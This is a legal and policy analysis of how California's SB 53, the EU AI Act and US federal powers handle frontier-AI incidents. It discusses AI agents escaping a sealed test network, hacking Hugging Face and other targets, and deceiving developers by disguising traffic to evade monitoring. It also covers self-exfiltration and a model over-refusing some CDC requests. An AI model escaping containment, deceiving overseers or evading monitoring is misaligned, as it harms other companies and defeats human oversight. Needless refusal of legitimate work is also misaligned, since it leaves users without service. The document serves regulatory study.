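SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A short deadline lets officials warn others while an attack is still going on, but the first report will contain more guesses. SB 53 deals with this by letting developers amend their reports.

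The statute does not define "discover", though the deadline depends on it. A developer might discover an incident when an engineer notices strange traffic in a log, or only weeks later, when its lawyers conclude that the traffic meets the statute's definition of an incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define the term themselves. A drafter could avoid this ambiguity by having the deadline run from when any employee has reason to believe that an incident has happened.

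The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few developers, this report may contain only a count of incidents and a few general sentences. The secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from learning much from the incidents.

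### A breakout, tested against the definition

Suppose a developer is using a sealed network to test how well its AI agents can hack. The agents run on a model above the compute threshold. The agents find a flaw in the network, reach the internet, enter another company's servers and copy files. The other company spends $3 million on investigation and repairs. Nobody is killed or injured.

SB 53 has four definitions of a critical safety incident, and the developer must report the breakout only if it fits at least one.

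| Type of incident | Words that decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets at a frontier model's weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | No report |
| Catastrophic harm | "materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably no report |
| Loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | No report |
| Deception of the developer | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Depends on how the agents got out |

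The agents plainly escaped their developer's control, but SB 53 counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Whether the breakout meets the definition of catastrophic harm is more arguable. It was the kind of event the definition covers, because it was a cyberattack without human oversight and the agents evaded control. But the natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm passes one of the statute's cutoffs, and $3 million is far below the monetary one. A regulator could argue that any harm from this kind of event is enough, because one of the closing clauses requires courts to interpret the statute "liberally", but a court would probably reject this reading because it would make the cutoffs nearly pointless.

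SB 53's reporting rules leave out property damage, and it would be hard to argue that they cover it by implication, because the legislature included it elsewhere in the statute. The whistleblower provisions have their own definition of a critical safety incident, which covers the theft of model weights if it causes property damage.

Deception is the only type of incident under SB 53 that requires no harm. The agents must have deceived the developer, for example by disguising their traffic as routine maintenance, in order to defeat its controls or monitoring. Using access that the developer had left open would not be deception, and exploiting a software flaw may not be either. The deception must have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". The developer designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, so this exception probably does not help it. The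 deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer would answer that the episode revealed a badly built network, not a more dangerous model, and SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase.

The developer must therefore report the breakout if the agents hid what they were doing and the deception showed that the danger had grown. Otherwise, it probably does not have to. If the attack had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the loss-of-control definition would apply with or without deception.

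*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the statute, considered that a mistake. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) likewise describes developers as having to report only deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. That description omits deception, which could matter in a real case. Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

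Even a developer with no duty to report a breakout may have violated another part of SB 53. If its framework promised constant monitoring of tests and nobody monitored them, it failed to comply with the framework. If it told the public that its tests were strictly controlled, it may have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The simplest amendment would delete the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control definition. But then a developer might have to report every agent that opened a folder without permission, and officials could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. A narrower amendment could cover any unsupervised entry into someone else's computer system. That would include the breakout, but not an escape that the developer stopped at the edge of its own network, even though such an escape may be just as informative.

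### Who checks

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check a developer's work. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it may use them sparingly. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, an earlier draft required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill.

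SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026, so auditors would have been at work in the year of the Hugging Face breach. We cannot know whether they would have noticed a weak test network.

Illinois has now restored the independent audit requirement. Starting in 2028, developers with more than $500 million of revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes this as a compliance audit. A compliance auditor checks whether a developer did what the law and the developer's own framework require, so a developer whose framework promises little can pass easily. An auditor who also judged whether the safeguards were good enough would be more useful, but would need an agreed standard, which doesn't exist yet.

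Auditors also have a familiar conflict of interest, because the company they audit pays them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

California passed two laws about AI auditors in 2026. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither act seems to require frontier developers to hire a verifier or auditor, which leaves any such requirement to later legislation.

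### What a violation costs, and who may sue

A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company in this class, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations. The total could be substantial if each misleading statement or day of delay counts separately, but a court may well treat one concealed incident as a single violation. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

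SB 53 applies these penalties only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so. The attorney general might still sue them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other statutes.

In Illinois and California, only the attorney general may seek the penalties. New York has also set up a unit to enforce its act. Barring private parties from seeking penalties protects developers from numerous suits over paperwork and helps keep their disclosures from being used against them by opposing lawyers. But if the attorney general lacks the staff or the will to act, no one else can seek the penalties. SB 53 preserves other legal rights, so people who suffer harm can still sue under ordinary tort law.

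No action to enforce SB 53 had been widely reported by early December 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists public nuisance and unfair competition as the claims in Attorney General Bonta's suit. Bonta may be relying on SB 53 within the unfair competition claim. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, and those assurances resemble the misleading statements that SB 53 forbids. But his choice of claims suggests that the older laws offered him more. Nuisance law allows a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 provides only monetary remedies, except in its whistleblower protections.

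### Is disclosure enough?

The best argument for a disclosure law is that legislators do not yet know which precautions work. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting a valuable technology. The legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. If every large developer has to write about the same ten topics, outsiders can compare their disclosures, and a company that omits an obvious safeguard will look careless.

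Politics was also a reason. SB 1047 would have imposed real controls, but several of the largest developers fought it and it never became law. SB 53 was a compromise that Newsom would sign, and other states have since copied much of it.

Critics object that SB 53 lets each company set its own standard. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The companies' frameworks lend some support to the critics' objection. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers recommended that Meta arrange for audits of its framework and make the thresholds in it measurable. If a threshold can't be measured, nobody, including the attorney general, can prove that a model has passed it. The reviewers also told another developer to reverse its "backsliding" on promises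 to pause.

SB 53's duty to comply may discourage strong promises. A developer that commits to weekly outside testing breaks the law if it misses a week, while a rival that promises to test "as appropriate" can hardly break it. Competition for a good reputation encourages stronger commitments, and a customer such as a bank may insist on a serious framework, but the law still gives a cautious lawyer reason to cut commitments. A minimum standard would reduce this problem because the rival could no longer promise so little.

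*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report on which the legislature drew for SB 53, proposed outside assessment of risks as well as disclosure. Wiener said in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), but they returned to the agenda sooner.

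### California's response to the breakouts

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave the state's Government Operations Agency deadlines for the two auditor laws. The agency must publish application rules for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete its first tasks under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on four changes to the law:

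- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large developers;
- independent verification of frameworks and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control.

Auditors and a kill switch had both been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

The advice, which Newsom released on 18 November, went beyond his questions. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the advisers propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. This would answer the complaint that companies write their own rules, but someone still has to decide what the standards should be. The advisers propose that the state refer to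 national and international standards.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents instead of 15 days, which makes the missing definition of "discover" more important. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers, so that they would not depend on a developer for their next contract.

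The shutdown power would apply when a developer refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. An order could take effect far sooner than a lawsuit. The developer would have to show in advance that it can shut down its models, but it can shut down only the copies it controls, not downloaded or stolen ones. Officials might also hesitate to order a shutdown because of the harm to hospitals and other customers that depend on the model.

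The most unusual proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. As with the 10^26 threshold, computation is easier to measure than what the state wants to regulate. Engineers already use AI to write code, and it will be difficult to specify how little human direction there must be before a model counts as improving itself.

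None of this was law in early December 2026. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Newsom planned another executive order to let agencies prepare for them. Only the legislature can create the duties themselves. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Ziosi and twelve co-authors argue in a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

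## How the European Union turns a broad statute into specific duties

SB 53 makes a large developer describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then follow that description. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring a developer to assess and reduce the largest risks of its models. The Act does not explain how, so a developer has to work that out from guidelines by the European Commission (the EU's executive), a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted, and finally a framework that the company writes itself.

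### One duty, four texts

*Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in an annotated copy, requires a company that provides a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including those from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. The company must also run adversarial tests, secure the model and the hardware it runs on, and report serious incidents.

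A systemic risk is a risk specific to the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, so it could cover harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, which SB 53 leaves out.

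According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed the Act's threshold but not SB 53's. A distilled copy that took 6 × 10^24 would fall below both, but the Commission can still designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt the developer, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

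| Text | Who wrote it | Legal force | What it adds about cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | EU legislators | Binding | Nothing specific: reduce systemic risk |
| Guidelines | The Commission | The Commission's own reading, which does not bind courts or companies | Serious cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Voluntary, with the Commission's approval | Attacks by the model are a risk that signatories must address |
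| Framework | The developer | A company document that the Commission can examine | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Article 55 requires it to mitigate systemic risk, and the Code requires it to include cyberattacks in its list of risks. The developer's framework might then say that if the model breaks into a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, only vetted customers may use it. An engineer can run that test and report the result. The three-in-ten threshold is the first measurable figure in the sequence from statute to Code to framework, and the developer sets it.

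Unlike California's law, however, the Act itself requires developers to reduce the risk, so the Commission could find that a developer broke the Act even though it followed its framework, if that framework was too weak.

### What signing the Code changes

The EU published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern general-purpose models more widely. Arab 48 reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

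Signing the code mainly affects how a developer proves that it has complied. Under Article 55, a company may rely on an approved code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

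The Commission has also indicated that it will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the Code, and that they can count on "increased trust", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the best guide to how the texts fit together. This assurance is useful to a company's lawyers, but it is not a safe harbor, because a signatory that breaks the Act can still be fined.

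### How European courts read a statute

The EU Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. Its settled rule is to consider a provision's wording together with its context and purpose. Lawyers call an interpretation that gives great weight to purpose "purposive". EU judges have a practical reason to look beyond the wording, since a statute exists in 24 official languages and every version is equally authentic. They often find the purpose in the recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU statute.

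Interpreting a law by its purpose helps when the law covers a technology that changes every few months, because judges can apply an old rule to an event its drafters did not imagine. The Code provides for purposive interpretation for this reason. This approach also makes the law harder to predict, because a company can read the words of a duty when it needs to act but may wait years to learn what a court thinks the duty is for.

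### Serious incidents, read two ways

Article 55 requires a developer to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act calls an incident serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
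- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition fits models badly because legislators wrote it for the original draft, which dealt with AI systems that had a particular purpose. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, legislators added rules for the general-purpose models inside such systems but did not adapt the definition.

OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and EU law does not class Hugging Face as critical infrastructure. The only category of reportable harm that could plausibly apply is harm to property. Property here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. If that reading is right, OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

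On the purposive reading, the definition should serve the purpose of reports. Developers know far more about their models than the Commission does, and reports are meant to reduce that gap so that officials can see a systemic risk developing. A definition that leaves out most cyberattacks would defeat this purpose. The Commission's guidelines accordingly include serious cybersecurity breaches, and give cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as examples. In self-exfiltration the model itself commits the breach, so the guidelines seem to cover attacks by models as well as on them. The Code likewise requires a report if a signatory's model directly or indirectly led to such a breach.

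| Event | Narrow reading | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter another company's servers and copy files | No report | Report |
| Intruders copy the weights of a model on sale in Europe | No report | Report |
| Agents flood a software registry with packages, some of which try to steal passwords | No report | Probably report, if the breach is serious enough |
| Agents try to escape, but the developer stops them at the edge of its network | No report | Unclear |

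The registry example describes a real event from May 2026, when OpenAI's agents sent hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a library of software for programmers. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about RubyGems, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason. If so, the ambiguity has already kept information from the Commission.

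The narrow reading is defensible, however. Legislators could have rewritten the definition when they added models, but they didn't. A company that could be fined 3% of its turnover can fairly ask that the statute, rather than non-binding guidelines, set out its duties. A court might accept the purposive reading for the future and still hesitate to fine a developer that had relied on the plain words.

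The Commission could remove some of this doubt by amending its guidelines, which requires no new legislation. The institute wants the guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model count and to cover near misses that reveal a materially greater risk. It also suggests protecting people who report incidents from penalties, as aviation does. Under the Code, a report is already not treated as an admission of wrongdoing, but this protects the reporter less than the aviation approach would.

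### Models that are still under test

Both readings assume that the Act covers the model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible.

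A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise under which the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act applies once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. The Act's text partly supports this. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development, and the research exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world one when the agents reach the internet. However, Article 55 binds only providers of models that fall within the Act's definition, so its mention of development may cover only the development of models that later go on sale.

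The Hugging Face case is easier because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July 2026, after the incident began but before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An incident counts even if a model leads to it only indirectly, so Sol's part is probably enough to require a report, and a useful report would have to describe the unreleased model too. This reasoning would not apply to an incident that involved only internal models.

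The official's compromise also has an awkward result. The time to build a secure test network is before the test, which is when the Commission says it will not enforce. The prospect of enforcement after an escape gives developers a reason to take care, but officials could not order a better network in advance on that basis. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that this leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Act can apply "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

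### The Commission's powers

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion, while California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

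The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out a regulation, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission can evaluate a model. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer cannot learn what the tests are. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they had a contract with that developer or another one in the previous 12 months. This avoids much of the conflict of interest that arises when a developer hires its own auditor.

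Before fining a company, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings, and gives it at least 21 days to reply. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can act before opening proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct at issue to impose a fine.

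At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would cut off European customers, but it might not stop a developer in California from using the model on its own servers.

### How it has used them

The Commission's only known uses of these powers are requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August, so 24 August is more likely.

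The requests came in two sets. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office, and it also covered copyright. The larger set therefore had little to do with catastrophic risk.

Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in these matters, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title could matter because, according to Mondaq, the rules for AI systems don't require a company to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the request is made by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. Under the rules for models, however, every request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading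 information.

On 9 October the Commission convened the Scientific Panel for a special meeting on loss of control. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the Commission a formal alert about a model, which lets the Commission request information, evaluate the model and demand changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. No such alert had become public by early December.

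Five days after the meeting, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that story in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The investigation consisted of asking questions, and the Commission had not announced formal proceedings.

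The Commission sent the two companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that she had received incident reports but lacked the full picture, and that she had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A wider definition of "serious incident" would not help with events that the developer has not noticed.

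By early December 2026, nobody had reported a compulsory evaluation, a restriction on a model or a fine under these rules. Four months is a short time for a new regulator. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects regulators to issue more orders to correct practices than large fines in the first year, as they did under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. He told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

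### Objections to the European approach

A statute has to be vague if it is to last. Careful developers cannot tell exactly what words such as "adequate" and "serious" require, and the vagueness gives careless developers an excuse. But a precise list written in 2024 would probably have omitted agents that break out of a test and attack another company, and the broad words at least allow the Commission to ask about them. Broad wording works only if the Commission quickly explains what it means. For incidents during testing, the Commission has so far explained it mostly through spokesmen and unnamed officials.

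Critics also suspect that the industry weakened the Code. Companies took part in the consultations, and they had leverage because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign. But they do not seem to have got everything they wanted. For instance, the Code requires reports on cyberattacks that the Act's own definition seems to leave out. The companies' influence may lie more in how much the system relies on their reports about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about computing power and test results.

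Strict rules could lead developers to release models late in Europe, or not at all. This would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a developer that stays out of the EU market escapes most of the Act while its AI agents can still attack European computers. American export-control orders, not strict EU rules, caused the best-known delay of 2026, when the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can now compel access, but that power is much weaker when another government has forbidden the company to give it.

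The most serious practical weakness is a shortage of staff. The AI Office employs about 125 people, which Benifei considers nowhere near enough. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe put the total at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The companies the office supervises have far more engineers.

The Commission has some outside help. It has appointed Professor Abate, a specialist in the verification and control of AI-enabled systems, as lead scientific adviser, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Employees and contractors of developers can report wrongdoing anonymously, and companies that build on someone else's model can file a formal complaint about its provider. The public cannot use the ordinary complaints tool for breaches of Article 55, so for reports of these the Commission depends heavily on insiders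 and business customers, many of whom have reasons to keep quiet.

Outside experts can test a model, but they cannot decide whether to take action against its developer. That decision is politically difficult because most of the leading developers are American, President Trump opposes regulating them, and earlier EU investigations of American technology companies angered the US government. Benifei has asked the Commission to guarantee the AI Office political backing and operational independence, as well as more technical staff.

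## Powers the United States government already has

Congress has not given any federal agency the kind of powers over frontier models that the European Commission has. To act against a dangerous model, federal officials would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for wars, trade, foreign emergencies and government purchasing.

| Power | Legal test | What it could compel | Use on AI | Weak point |
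|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Priority for government orders, acceptance of contracts, allocation of goods and services, reports | Reports on training under President Biden; a threat against Anthropic | May not cover a product that the company doesn't make |
| Export controls | A controlled item is going to a restricted place, user or use | A licence before export or a change of use abroad | Chips since 2022 | Little hold on what a developer does at home |
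| Emergency economic powers | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | An end to transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Limits on investment in Chinese AI | No hold on purely domestic activity |
| Procurement | The government is the buyer | Whatever lawful terms the seller accepts | "Any lawful use" terms; the exclusion of Anthropic | The seller can refuse |

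### How far an old statute stretches

Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide the best reading themselves. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new. Congress can also expressly leave a decision to the executive, in which case courts mainly check that officials stayed within the limits it set.

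The major questions doctrine is another obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the doctrine also applies to presidents' actions, and that the Court recently used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

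If the Commerce Department required a licence for every American training run above 10^26 operations, on the theory that the finished model might later go abroad, a judge applying *Loper Bright* would ask whether that theory was the best reading of a statute about exports, not just a reasonable one. It probably isn't. Under the major questions doctrine, the judge would also want clear authorization from Congress before letting a trade agency license an entire industry. The same doctrines help a developer resist officials who want it to remove safeguards.

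### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to fill government orders before its other orders, and agencies use this power routinely, even for software. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Officials used these broader powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have seldom had to decide how far these powers extend.

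Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows the government to collect information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10^23, a lower threshold that SB 53 doesn't include. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. A later president could restore the reporting requirement without a new statute, though reporting alone doesn't require developers to change their models.

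In principle, Title I could do more. A president might order a developer to accept a contract for securing its weights, or block a risky training run by allocating the chips for it to other users. Nobody has tried this. The allocation language looks broad enough, but Congress wrote it to increase defence production, and a court might well treat stopping production as a different kind of power.

In February 2026, Rozenshtein wrote that the Defense Production Act would expire in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration has since announced that it would use the Act to spend $150 million on fuel production. Congress has therefore presumably extended at least part of the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the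 economy. Such uses make it easier to argue that the Act covers AI, but they also give Congress a reason to narrow it.

### The threat against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to remove its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

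According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline on 24 February 2026 to agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Whether the Act allowed this depends on what Hegseth would have ordered. If he wanted only different contract terms, the government could argue that Claude would be the same model with the same weights, and that the allocation power covers "conditions". Anthropic could answer that it did not sell Claude without those limits to anyone, so this would be a new product. The regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein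 thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here.

An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best argument is that the Defense Production Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has written that a duty to make unfamiliar products "ought to be clearly stated in the law". A magistrate judge earlier refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone under the All Writs Act. That law only fills gaps in other laws, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act.

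Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February, so no court ruled on this. But a threat can make companies comply even without a ruling. Refusing a valid order is a crime, so a company would probably obey under protest and ask a judge for a quick restraining order. Anthropic did not give in, but other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

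### Procurement, and the exclusion of Anthropic

The government can attach conditions to what it buys. An agency could, for example, buy AI only from developers that secure their model weights, report incidents and let outsiders test their models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used this power for a different purpose in January 2026, when he ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts.

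A seller can refuse such terms if it can afford to lose the business. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, while its reported valuation later passed $900 billion. Excluding a supplier is a stronger measure than cancelling its contract, because other contractors must also stop using its products in their government work. Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court.

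| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | California district court, 27 August 2026: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

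The California court found no sign of sabotage. Once the department installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not see, change or switch off anything. The court also found that Hegseth had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. His earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against the government, because an order under that act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

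The appeals court in Washington held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". The court also found that the exclusion resulted from the failed contract talks, not from Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because the words around it describe sabotage and malice. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the exclusion under § 4713 stands for now.

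This ruling matters for catastrophic risk because training is one of the main ways developers make models refuse dangerous requests. Such refusals are never perfectly accurate. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On the majority's reading, officials may treat refusals instilled by training as a supply-chain risk, even if the developer added them to prevent a disaster. Officials don't have to exclude the developer, but a developer that depends on government customers now has a reason to sell them a model with fewer safeguards.

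The department also has a serious argument. Software that refuses an order during a battle could get people killed, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the military fights. But that is a stronger reason for the department to buy from another company than to stop contractors from using Claude. Anthropic accepted that the department could buy elsewhere and offered to help it switch.

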